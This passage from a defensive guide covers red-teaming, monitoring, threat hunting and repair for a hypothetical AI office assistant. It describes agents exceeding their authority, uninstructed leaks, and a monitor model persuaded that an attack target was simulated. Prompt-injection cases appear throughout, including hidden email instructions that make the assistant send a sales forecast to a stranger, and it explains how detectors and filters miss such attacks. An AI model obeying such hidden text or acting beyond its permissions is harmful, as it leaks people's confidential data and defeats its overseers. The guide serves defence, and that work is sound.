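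A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a clean result more than a bad one. If the office assistant ignores every hidden instruction while suspecting a test, it may be less careful with real mail. If it sends out the planted forecast, the company should not dismiss the leak just because the model thought the recipient was invented. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. The test may still overstate or understate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

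The company can measure some of this itself. It can run the same scenario with and without a sentence that names the test's purpose, and if the success rate changes, the finding should give both rates. Sorting attempts by whether the model mentioned a test is less reliable, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, and the supplier may not show customers the model's reasoning. The company can also compare how the assistant handles ordinary requests in the copy and in live use, where it has a million sessions a month. OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and real use, and adversarial audits, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out the limits of each.

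## Monitoring and responding as the blue team

The red team's results apply to a copy of the assistant. The live version handles 50,000 sessions a day, and the blue team has to find the few in which someone is attacking it. The team can do this only if the assistant leaves records that let them distinguish an attack from an odd request.

### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | Main limit |
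|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the employee's requests | whether anyone asked for the action | staff write private things in them |
| Retrieved material: mail and documents the model read | a hidden instruction and its sender | copies confidential mail into the log |
| Outputs: the model's replies | threats, false answers, leaks to the user | a harmless reply can accompany a harmful action |
| Tool calls: searches, files opened, messages sent | what the assistant did, and in what order | do not explain why |
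| Identities: the person or program behind each action | a stolen account | little use if several programs share an account |
| Permission changes | new access shortly before a theft | most are routine |
| Outbound traffic: connections and data leaving the network | a leak that bypasses the mail tool | encryption usually hides the content |

The records are most useful when a session number links them. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize her mail, and a stranger's email gets it to send the stranger the sales forecast. Because the assistant acts with her rights, the tool call alone would make her look like the thief. Investigators can see from her request and the stranger's email that she didn't ask for this. The log should contain the email's text as it reached the model, since someone may delete the original.

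Identity records need to cover programs as well as people. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which CISA attacked two organisations at the same time. At one, the red team found an application with permission to read and write mail, stole its owner's log-in token and used the token to give the application a new secret key. The red team could then use the application to read mail, including the security team's. Most organisations' access rules do not cover this kind of permission. The office assistant is a similar application, so the blue team should get an alert whenever someone adds a key to it.

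Full logging creates a second archive of the company's mail, including medical notes and salary letters, which a thief could read without using the assistant. Privacy and employment law may also limit how closely an employer can watch its staff. The company should get legal advice before it starts logging and tell employees what it records. Analysts can do most of their daily work with times, accounts and tool calls. The full text can stay encrypted until a specific alert justifies opening it, and the system should log each time someone opens it.

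Storing text is fairly cheap, so most of the cost probably comes from the people and models that review it. Deciding how long to keep it is harder. Anthropic could find its January incident months later only because it still had the transcripts, but each extra month of stored mail gives a thief more to steal. One compromise is to delete the full text early, keep tool calls, identities and permission changes for longer, and suspend deletion for any session under investigation. The company would then sometimes know that the assistant sent a file but no longer be able to find out why.

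### Four kinds of detector

A *fixed rule* raises an alert when the assistant does something specific, such as sending a file marked confidential outside the company. Rules are easy to run, and an analyst can see immediately why one raised an alert. They miss whatever their author did not foresee. For example, if the assistant copies figures from the forecast into a new message, that message has no confidential mark, so the rule raises no alert. The same rule flags every contract that an employee deliberately sends to the company's lawyers.

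*Unusual-behaviour detection* compares each session with a baseline of normal activity, so it can catch an attack that nobody has described before. However, unusual activity is often innocent. At the end of a quarter, for example, the finance department may send out far more documents than usual and set off many false alerts. The method can also miss attacks. An attacker who takes one document a week may never stand out, and if an attacker was already active when the company built the baseline, that activity will count as normal.

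*Trained classifiers* are models that have learned from labelled examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack. They recognise rewordings that a rule would miss, but they make mistakes on material unlike their examples. A classifier trained on English attacks may miss the same attacks in Portuguese. It may also flag a security newsletter that quotes a hidden instruction to warn readers about it. Lowering the score that triggers an alert catches more attacks but also produces more false alerts.

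*A second model that reviews activity* can check whether the assistant's actions fit the request, for instance by detecting that the assistant sent a file when an employee asked for a summary. Its particular weakness is that it also reads the attacker's text, which can manipulate it. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reports an attack that turns popular Anthropic and OpenAI agents against users who employ them for defence. A reviewer can also accept a bad argument from the model it is monitoring, as an Anthropic monitor did when it agreed that the target of an attack was simulated.

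According to Abuadbba and colleagues, language models doing defensive work also report threats that do not exist and miss threats scattered through large volumes of harmless data. Newer models may do better, so the company should measure both errors on its own sessions. The company should also give the reviewer no tools, so that a misleading email can corrupt only the reviewer's verdict.

Combining detectors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the reviewer and the assistant run on the same model, one well-written email may mislead both. A rule about recipients works the same way however persuasive the email is.

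### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 10 of the hypothetical office assistant's 1,000,000 monthly sessions are attacks, and that a detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

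Of the month's 1,009 alerts, 9 are real and 1,000 are false, so only about 0.9% are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a month. Analysts would spend more than four hours each working day on about 50 alerts, and a real attack would appear roughly every other day. Analysts who see over a hundred false alerts for each real one will be tempted to close them without looking.

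Even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, the share of real alerts would still be just under 1%, because innocent sessions produce nearly all of the alerts. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut false alerts to about 100 and raise that share to about 8%.

If the company cannot improve the detector that much, it can add a second check, such as a model that reviews only the flagged sessions. Suppose this check keeps 8 of the 9 true alerts and 20 of the 1,000 false ones. The queue falls to 28 alerts, which take 2 hours and 20 minutes a month to review, and more than a quarter of them are true. But the second check also discards one real attack, so the company now misses two attacks out of ten.

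Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage the lost attack does. The company can limit the risk by sending an alert straight to a person whenever a file has already left the company. It can also have analysts read a random sample of the discarded alerts, but a sample of 50 out of 981 has only about a 5% chance of including the lost attack. Sampling is better for detecting when the check has begun to discard a whole category of alerts.

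In practice, the company does not know how many attacks took place. It can estimate the detection rate by planting its own attacks, and the false-alarm rate from the alerts that analysts investigate and close. Threat hunters look for the attacks that raised no alert.

In CISA's exercise, security tools at one target, a government services organisation, raised alerts about the red team, but the queue was too long and nobody acted on them. According to IntelFusions, the alerts were rated medium or low severity, and thousands of false ones, many rated higher, buried them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the organisation did not know about the breach until CISA told it.

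The other target, a water utility, also received an alert with only a medium rating, but its staff investigated and isolated the affected machines. An analyst who works strictly from the highest rating down could have missed the attack in either place. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the attack methods as nearly identical, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, the government organisation had other problems besides the number of false alerts. It had several security teams that could not see each other's consoles, and defenders closed one alert as false after failing to find out who owned the server. Two organisations are too few to show how much each problem contributed.

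### From alert to recovery

CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give US agencies standard procedures for identifying, remediating, recovering from and tracking incidents, and for coordinating the response. The company needs a shorter version for its assistant. Suppose the assistant has just tried to send the sales forecast to an unknown address.

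The first step is to *hold the action*. The mail server can do this automatically, before anyone reads the alert, because a false alarm delays the employee only briefly. Once the message is sent, the company can do little except ask the recipient to delete it.

*Triage* means deciding whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. The analyst compares the employee's request with the retrieved email and the tool call, then searches for the same email in other mailboxes. If an outsider has sent it to all 2,000 employees, the blue team should handle the resulting alerts as one attack.

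The blue team then *revokes the credentials* that the attacker could use, which can require more than changing a password. In CISA's exercise, the red team's secret key belonged to the application, so it would have kept working after the application's owner changed their password. According to IntelFusions, CISA recommends a written and rehearsed procedure for revoking tokens.

Revoking credentials may not end a task that already has the files it needs, so the team also has to stop the agent. It should start with the session concerned and widen the response only if other sessions are affected. Turning off the email-sending tool for everyone is often enough, and staff can still get summaries of their mail.

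Before engineers reset anything, someone has to preserve the session, the assistant's memory, its exact version and settings, and the original email. Otherwise, restoring a clean copy may erase the only evidence of what happened. The team should move the email out of the mailboxes so that the assistant cannot read it again, but should not delete it.

While handling an incident, responders should avoid the company's own email. CISA's red team read the security team's messages to check whether anyone had noticed the attack. The AI office assistant could also retrieve a message about the incident the next time someone asks for a summary.

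The company must *notify those affected*, who may include the employee and customers named in a leaked document, as well as a regulator where the law requires it. They need to know what left the company, when, and what they can do about it. If the hidden instruction came from a supplier's hijacked mailbox, the company should tell the supplier the same day, because the supplier's other customers may be receiving similar mail.

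Finally, the team *restores* the assistant with new keys, a cleared memory, and checked instructions and permissions. The team can keep the sending tool off until engineers have closed the route the attacker used.

### Who may stop the assistant

Switching the assistant off ends the attack but interrupts the work of 2,000 people. Discussing whether this is justified could easily take longer than the attack. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of another firm's cases, intruders had stolen data within 72 minutes. These figures describe ordinary intrusions, whereas the office assistant already has access to the mail and could send out a document in seconds.

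The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections should run automatically, which people may step in without approval, and which decisions to reserve for whoever is responsible for the service. The false-alert rate limits what the company can automate. If every alert from the first detector shut down the whole assistant, it would stop about 50 times a day. Even after the second check, false alerts would cause an average of one needless shutdown every working day. Automatic actions should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse, as in these invented rules:

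| Action | Who may order it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one message | the mail server, automatically | an analyst releases or removes it |
| End one session and revoke its credentials | any analyst on duty | the analyst tells the employee |
| Turn off sending for everyone | the senior analyst on shift, alone | the analyst calls the system owner at once |
| Switch off the assistant | the senior analyst on shift, alone, if documents are still leaving | the analyst calls the manager who accepts the remaining risk |
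| Turn it back on | the manager who accepts the remaining risk | the manager records the reasons |

This table lists the system owner only as someone to call. Complaints about an outage reach the owner within minutes, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and may fall on customers, so the owner has a reason to wait for more evidence before halting the assistant. If the company hasn't already decided who can order a halt, a junior analyst on the night shift has to choose between defying the owner and letting the assistant run. Even a halt as fast as OpenAI's can't start until the analyst decides.

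The company should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for stopping the assistant in good faith. Otherwise, analysts may hesitate to use the authority the table gives them.

The FBI suggests testing two protections on one important service and repeating an everyday task after each test to confirm the service still works. The company could turn off sending for ten minutes, check that no messages go out, and ask an employee to request a summary.

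### US guidance on rogue agents

The response described so far is for an attack, but the assistant might send the forecast without anyone instructing it to. The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026 covers this case. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests.

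Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices under five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and make the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and validate and secure the monitors.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
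- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

NIST, NSA and CISA call an agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls a "control incident". They exclude actions that result mainly from prompt injection, because they count an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. If the office assistant leaks the forecast, the company has an ordinary security incident when a stranger's email caused the leak, but may have a control incident when no such text exists. The blue team usually cannot tell which at first, so in either case it should hold the message and revoke the credentials, then look for the cause in the retrieved material.

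The guidance also covers near-misses, events that did not become incidents but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If the mail server blocks an uninstructed message, for example, the company should investigate as though the message had gone out, because the block may fail next time. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to score the severity of both, but leave severity scores for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies may rate the same event differently.

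*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece of 3 December, criticised the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does recommend that organisations coordinate with affected parties and create channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped in the UK institute's July test, in which a member of the public challenged the malicious code while the agent was still running.

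The criticism is stronger on who has to act. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and may also apply to those that deploy them. A software maintainer deceived by someone else's agent belongs to none of these groups. Because the practices are voluntary, the maintainer cannot use them to demand a warning, logs or help with repairs. The company with the office assistant can do better by deciding in advance who will contact outsiders, what evidence it will share and who will pay for the clean-up.

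### Measuring the blue team

A red-team exercise lets the company measure the blue team against known attacks. The *share detected* is the fraction of the red team's attacks that the blue team recognised. An alert that nobody acts on should not count as a detection. Otherwise, the government organisation in CISA's exercise would get credit for the alerts it ignored. *Time to detection* runs from the red team's first action until a person recognises the attack. *Time to containment* runs from that same action until the red team can do no further harm.

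The company needs to report both times beside the share of attacks detected, because a team that catches two of ten attacks in five minutes has a better average time than one that catches all ten in an hour. It should also report false alerts and the hours spent on them, because a blue team can raise the share it detects by flagging almost everything.

Isolating compromised machines quickly may not stop an attack. The water utility's staff isolated three workstations in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, cutting off the red team's control. According to IntelFusions, CISA then continued from an assumed breach, as though an attacker had already got in. The defenders caught the red team again later, but the team still took over the utility's whole Windows domain using a password left in a readable file. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, treats the utility's response as a pass,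 while Paganini writes in a headline that CISA fully compromised both organisations. Both descriptions are fair, because Starks is describing how quickly the utility responded and Paganini how far the attackers got.

All three measures are less meaningful if the blue team knows about the test. Normally, an analyst who opens one of the day's 50 alerts has good reason to expect a false one. If the analyst knows that the red team will attack on Tuesday, every alert that day looks more suspicious, and the analyst can keep searching until the attack turns up. The share detected rises and the time to detection falls, even though the detectors and staffing haven't changed. Time to containment also falls, because the deputy and the person who can revoke credentials stay available.

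Knowing about the exercise in advance can also make the results worse. An analyst who assumes that every strange event is part of the exercise may respond slowly or ignore a real attacker.

CISA (2024) divides its SILENTSHIELD assessments into two parts. The red team first imitates a foreign state's hackers over a long period, without advance notice, and measures how long such hackers could stay on the network. It then works directly with the organisation.

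The current rules bar the red team from the live office assistant, but the control group can still measure detection by adding records of attacks on the copy to the blue team's ordinary queue. The records must look live, since an unfamiliar account name would reveal the test. Measuring containment properly would require an unannounced exercise on the live assistant. In either case, the control group should compare staffing and the time spent on each alert with the previous month's. If analysts spent twice as long on every alert, someone may have told them about the test.

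## Hunting for what the alarms missed

The blue team's detector catches nine of the month's ten attacks on the office assistant. The tenth raises no alert, so someone has to look for it in the logs. Bianco describes a repeatable way to do this in *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*. PEAK stands for "Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge" and comes from Splunk, which makes log-search software.

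Bianco also helped create an older framework, Sqrrl, first published in 2015. According to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*, he now thinks Sqrrl left out preparation and planning and included too little guidance on what a hunt should produce. PEAK has a planning phase before the search and a phase for using the results afterward.

### From a suspicion to a search

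A hunt usually starts with a hypothesis. The company can take one from its threat model, which includes an outsider who wants confidential documents, or from the red team, which got hidden instructions past the copy of the assistant in 6 of 300 attempts. It can find others in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which includes the theft of data through an agent's own tools.

Outside reports can point to threats the company had not considered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test sandbox and obtained the vendor's keys, the passwords that programs use to call a model. The same operation then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. In another case, a hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with the owners' traffic. The company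 should therefore check whether anyone else is using its key. If all the assistant's requests go through one gateway, hunters can compare the gateway's log with the model provider's usage records and investigate any request that appears only in the provider's records.

A hypothesis has to be narrow enough to test. Splunk's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* starts with data theft in general, then narrows it to one method of theft and one kind of data. It also lists four things to settle before the search: actor, behaviour, location and evidence. For the office assistant, the invented entries are:

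| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | an outsider without an account |
| Behaviour | a hostile message makes the assistant read a confidential document and send it to a new address |
| Location | last month's sessions and outgoing mail |
| Evidence | the assistant opens a confidential document and writes to an unfamiliar recipient, though the employee asked for neither |

Hunters should then check that the logs contain this evidence. The easiest way is to check whether the copy's log shows every step of the red team's six successful attacks on it. This can reveal gaps that nobody would notice by reading the logging policy. For example, if the log stores only a document's name, and someone has since removed the document's confidential mark, a search for confidential documents will miss it.

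### Searching a million sessions

Nobody can read a month's sessions, so the hunters narrow them down one filter at a time. All the numbers are invented. The mail server held the nine attacks that the detector caught, so they are not among the sent messages.

| Filter | Sessions left | Share of the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in the month | 1,000,000 | |
| The assistant sent mail outside the company | 40,000 | 4% |
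| The mail went to a domain the company had never written to | 1,200 | 3% |
| The session also read a confidential document | 60 | 5% |

The first three steps need only tool calls and addresses. The hunters then read the full text of the remaining 60 sessions, 0.006% of the month's total, without opening anyone else's mail. Reading them takes ten hours, at ten minutes each.

In 59 of the 60 sessions, the employee asked for the message, often to send a contract to a new customer's lawyers. In the other session, an employee asked for a summary of the morning's mail. One email contained a hidden instruction in Portuguese, and the assistant copied the sales forecast into a message to a stranger. The detector had been trained mostly on English attacks, and the copied figures weren't marked confidential. The hunter should call the blue team at once, before reading the remaining sessions, because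 the same sender may have emailed other employees.

Each filter can also discard an attack. If the assistant leaks the forecast through a shared link instead of an email, the first filter discards the session. The second filter has a bigger gap because it checks only the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Staff write to people at the big free mail services every day, so an attacker who opens a new account at one of them has a new address but a familiar domain. The hunters could filter by address instead, which would close this gap but leave many more sessions to read. A separate search limited to new addresses at free mail services might be a reasonable compromise.

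The hunters can test the filters on the red team's six successful attacks. If they treat the test mailboxes that stand in for outsiders as new recipients, the search should return all six. If it returns four, they can see which filter dropped the other two. Because six is a small sample, a search that returned all of them could still miss a third of similar attacks.

The last step is to turn the finding into a detector. Blocking the stranger's domain would help only briefly, because attackers can adapt. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. A rule about behaviour should last longer, such as having the mail server hold any message to a new domain if the session has read a confidential document. Last month, this rule would have held 60 messages, or three per working day,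 few enough for an analyst to check easily.

The rule misses whatever the search missed, so the next hunt should look somewhere else. PEAK also includes hunts that don't start with a hypothesis. Baseline hunts look for departures from normal activity, and others use machine learning to find sessions that resemble known good or bad behaviour. A baseline hunt for unusually long sessions would find an all-night exchange with a supplier's assistant.

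### Intruders, users and agents

In the hunt for the leaked forecast, hunters look for an intruder. They may also look for users who misuse an AI system against other people, or for agents that exceed their authority. These hunts need different data and raise different privacy problems.

| Target | Data needed | Who can permit the search | Privacy limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder attacking the system | incoming mail, log-ins, tool calls, outgoing mail | the company, for its own logs | staff are mostly victims; open their mail only where a session fits the hypothesis |
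| User misusing the system | requests, replies, and signs that accounts belong together | the company for its staff; the model provider for its customers, within its terms and the law | the suspect is a person with rights, so legal and personnel staff should agree first |
| Agent exceeding its authority | every action in order, and what the user and company had allowed | whoever runs the agent | few in a test with invented data; in live use, the transcript contains people's mail |

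Misuse is hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic found a Kenyan user who generated political posts in batches of 50 and told the model to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. The same user ran an identical template for retail brands. A person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Hunters therefore need to find out which accounts are linked and what happens to the text afterwards.

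The model provider can compare thousands of customers but may see the whole company as one account. The company knows which employee made a request and who received the result, so it is better placed to find out if an employee has been using the assistant to write threats. It should require a specific complaint or pattern before anyone reads that employee's sessions. Otherwise a hunt for misuse could become a way to watch staff whom a manager dislikes.

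The difficult part of investigating an agent is establishing what it was allowed to do. A log may show that the agent sent a file without showing that an employee had approved the transfer an hour earlier. Hunters need the request, the standing permissions and any later approval in one place.

### How AI developers find misuse

Developers of large models publish reports on some of their hunts for misuse. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-54002, its investigators were already looking into influence operations when they found an account that mass-produced political articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists. More than 250 fake commenting accounts on X promoted the articles.

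The sites looked independent, but they were all hosted behind a single deployment, and the operators had registered their domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It banned the account and the organisation, built detectors for similar behaviour, and published a sample of the sites along with the identifier that connected them.

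Outsiders can examine those sites and their hosting but cannot see the account records that connect the sites to a user of Anthropic's model. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. Their accounts' work overlapped, with one user writing posts for a German-language Telegram channel, another making its logo, and both producing material about the institute.

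OpenAI banned the accounts and examined 36 articles on the institute's website, 34 of which were copied from elsewhere. Readers can repeat that check, but the account data are private, so they cannot verify OpenAI's judgement that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

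Developers also depend on each other's findings. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report from outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits an Anthropic report with helping the company link an operation to someone it had already banned. Published methods can also give threat hunters hypotheses to test. Fake journalists appear again in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, so another developer could search for accounts that write news under many invented names.

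These reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and no developer can count the operations it missed. The reports may also omit how long a known operation lasted. For example, OpenAI banned a network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create fake personas and write messages to scam victims. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a reader complained that OpenAI had not said how long the network used ChatGPT before the ban. That figure would help outsiders judge how quickly the monitoring works, which a list of bans doesn't show.

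### Reading long transcripts

Hunting for agents that exceed their authority means reading transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, many of them dozens of printed pages long. At 30 pages each, they would fill about 190,000 pages. According to NIST, the US government's CAISI concluded that people could not review every transcript by hand and used language models to help search for cheating.

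CAISI, the UK institute and other evaluators have since described a method for searching logs. According to NIST, evaluators first prepare the logs. They then build a scanner, a program or model that looks for a particular behaviour, and repeatedly test and improve it. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* applies the method with a free tool. For the office assistant, a scanner could look for actions that neither the employee's request nor the standing permissions cover. Before relying on the scanner, hunters should compare its results with their own reading of the logs, as the red team does with its automated judge.

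In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool for large tests of agents. It helps people follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. That check is especially useful in a hunt, because a summary might state that the assistant "shared the forecast with a partner" when the transcript shows that the partner was a stranger and nobody had asked the assistant to share it. A hunter should find the exact request and tool call before accusing an employee or a model of anything.

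Transcript searches also turn up faults unrelated to the agent's intentions. Docent, a search tool from Transluce, revealed that a hacking benchmark lacked software packages that the agent tried to use. This made GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, look less capable than it was. Adding the packages raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

### What an empty hunt shows

If all 60 sessions had been innocent, the company would have learned that the search found no attack of this kind in last month's records. How reassuring that is would depend on how likely the search was to find such an attack if there had been one.

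Suppose the company thought, before searching, that there was a 50% chance that such an attack had escaped the detector. If the search would find 80% of these attacks, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5). If it would find only 30%, the chance falls to about 41%. If the logs do not record the evidence, the chance stays at 50% however long the hunters search.

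Splunk suggests setting a time limit on a hunt. In its example, a hunter who finds nothing after three days of searching concludes that the activity is "probably not happening". A time limit is sensible because there are always other things to hunt for, but the conclusion is justified only if three days of searching would probably have found the activity. Anthropic's first scan of its test transcripts, for instance, missed the January incident.

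The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the hacking cases it investigated. Anthropic points to the models' safeguards, which may well be the reason. But it would also have found nothing if attackers had used the models in ways that its searches do not recognise.

A hunt that finds no attack can still be useful, because the hunters may discover a missing log, an application with too many rights or a document with the wrong label. In *Measuring Hunting Success with PEAK*, Bianco recommends counting these gaps and weaknesses, and how many of them the responsible teams eventually fix. He also recommends counting the detectors that hunts create or improve, and tracking which attack techniques the team has hunted for.

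Counting hunts measures only how hard the team worked, and it rewards ten quick searches over one careful one. Counting the incidents found is not much better, because hunters don't control when anyone attacks. A team could find nothing for a year because it is bad at hunting or because nobody got past the alarms. *How to measure threat hunting effectiveness*, from the security company Expel, reports that threat intelligence and hunting teams found only 2% of the incidents the company investigated in 2025. Hunting can still be worthwhile at that rate, because hunters look for what other methods miss, and one missed intrusion can do more damage than many that raised an alarm.

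The figure also leaves out part of the benefit. If the office assistant's new rule stops another leak next month, the company will credit the detector, though the rule exists only because of the hunt. Bianco therefore suggests tracking incidents later found by detectors that hunters created. But a team could inflate the number of detectors by writing bad ones, so the company should also report how many false alerts each one produces. The rule from this hunt would produce about 59 a month.

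## Reporting, fixing and retesting

The engineers who repair the office assistant did not see the red team's attacks, so they depend on the team's written report. The manager who decides whether the repair is good enough depends on it too.

### What a finding contains

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* lists what an independent reviewer needs in order to understand a failure and try to reproduce it. The list includes the behaviour the testers expected, how they judged the result and why they chose a severity rating. A finding for the office assistant could look like this, with all details invented:

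| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | release 14 of the assistant, with the model version that the provider fixed for the test |
| Settings | sending tool on, written reasoning on, memory cleared before each attempt |
| Conditions | an outsider without an account hides instructions in material that the assistant reads while summarising an employee's mail |
| Behaviour | expected: a summary and no messages; observed: the assistant also sent the planted sales forecast to a mailbox playing a stranger |
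| Success rate | 6 of 300 attempts (2%): 3 of 50 with attachments, 2 of 50 with shared documents, 1 of 50 with forwarded threads, none of 50 in each of three other scenarios |
| Evidence | logs of all 300 attempts, with the successful attacks in a restricted annex |
| Harm under the threat model | rivals learn the company's plans; customers and staff lose their privacy |
| Uncertainty | a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3% if the attempts were independent; the invented mail may have affected the result |
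| Proposed owner | the system owner, who also informs the model provider |

The differences between three, two and one successes are too small to show which route is weakest, so the owner should not fix only the attachment route. The restricted annex holds the attack's exact wording so that the rest of the finding can circulate. The manager needs to know only how often the attack works and what it does.

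Choosing an owner for a finding is harder when several firms supply parts of the system. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) assigns developers the continuing work of defending models against prompt injection. Organisations that deploy agents can limit permissions, isolate the agent, monitor it and keep logs. The brief treats suppliers of tools and connecting software as a separate group. The finding should still name one person at the deploying company as its owner, because otherwise the company and the provider may each wait for the other to act.

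### Why severity depends on the system

Suppose a model obeys text that it was only supposed to read. The harm depends on what the surrounding software lets it do next.

| System | Result of the hidden text | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | a user who pastes in an article gets a summary with a silly line in it | minor, unless the user relies on it |
| Recruiting tool that scores CVs | a candidate gets an undeserved interview | moderate, since an interviewer may notice |
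| Office assistant | a stranger receives the sales forecast | serious, since nobody can call the message back |

The recruiting example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that once a model can call tools, prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools.

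Permissions therefore affect the rating as much as tools do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If the office assistant had that access instead of the same permissions as the employee using it, one hidden instruction could affect 2,000 mailboxes. The agencies also describe a procurement agent whose misuse goes unnoticed for longer because it looks like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs. An attack that is hard to detect deserves a higher rating because the attacker has more time to repeat it.

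By itself, a provider's severity rating for its model is of little use to a company using that model. The company should rate the failure in its own system, record the tools and permissions that rating is based on, and rate old findings again when it adds a tool.

### Comparing repairs

| Repair | Who can make it | What it does | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | the provider | makes the model less likely to obey hidden text | the company has to wait, and other behaviour may change |
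| Filter inputs or outputs | the company or the provider | stops attacks and documents that the filter recognises | new wordings get through, and some innocent mail does not |
| Remove a permission | the company | makes an action impossible, whatever the model decides | employees have to do that work themselves |
| Require human approval | the company | shows an employee the recipient and contents before a message leaves | people stop reading if the system asks too often |
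| Add detection | the company | shortens the time before someone responds | the document may already be gone |
| Withdraw the feature | the company | ends the risk from that feature | staff lose it and may turn to tools that the company does not control |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping earlier versions, so that operators can return an agent to known good behaviour. This works well if an update caused the failure, but it does not help if the previous version also obeyed hidden instructions.

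### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Retraining and filtering aim to stop the model from obeying hidden instructions, but at present neither can do so completely. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives the Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 position in its headline and reports that the agency urges controls in the harness (here, the software that connects a model to its tools and data). The agency announced its advice on that software in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. In joint guidance from May, the agency was more cautious, saying that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

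David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

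Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures make attacks harder, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that current language models do not inherently make. Blocking known phrases is even weaker because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Someone may yet design a language model that keeps instructions and data apart, but the company has to protect its mail until then.

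Limiting the damage from attacks can do more than trying to block every one. An outsider can keep trying new wordings with little effort, but no wording can make the assistant use a permission it does not have. David C therefore wants safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger cannot send mail from an employee's account, so an assistant that has read the stranger's mail should not be able to either.

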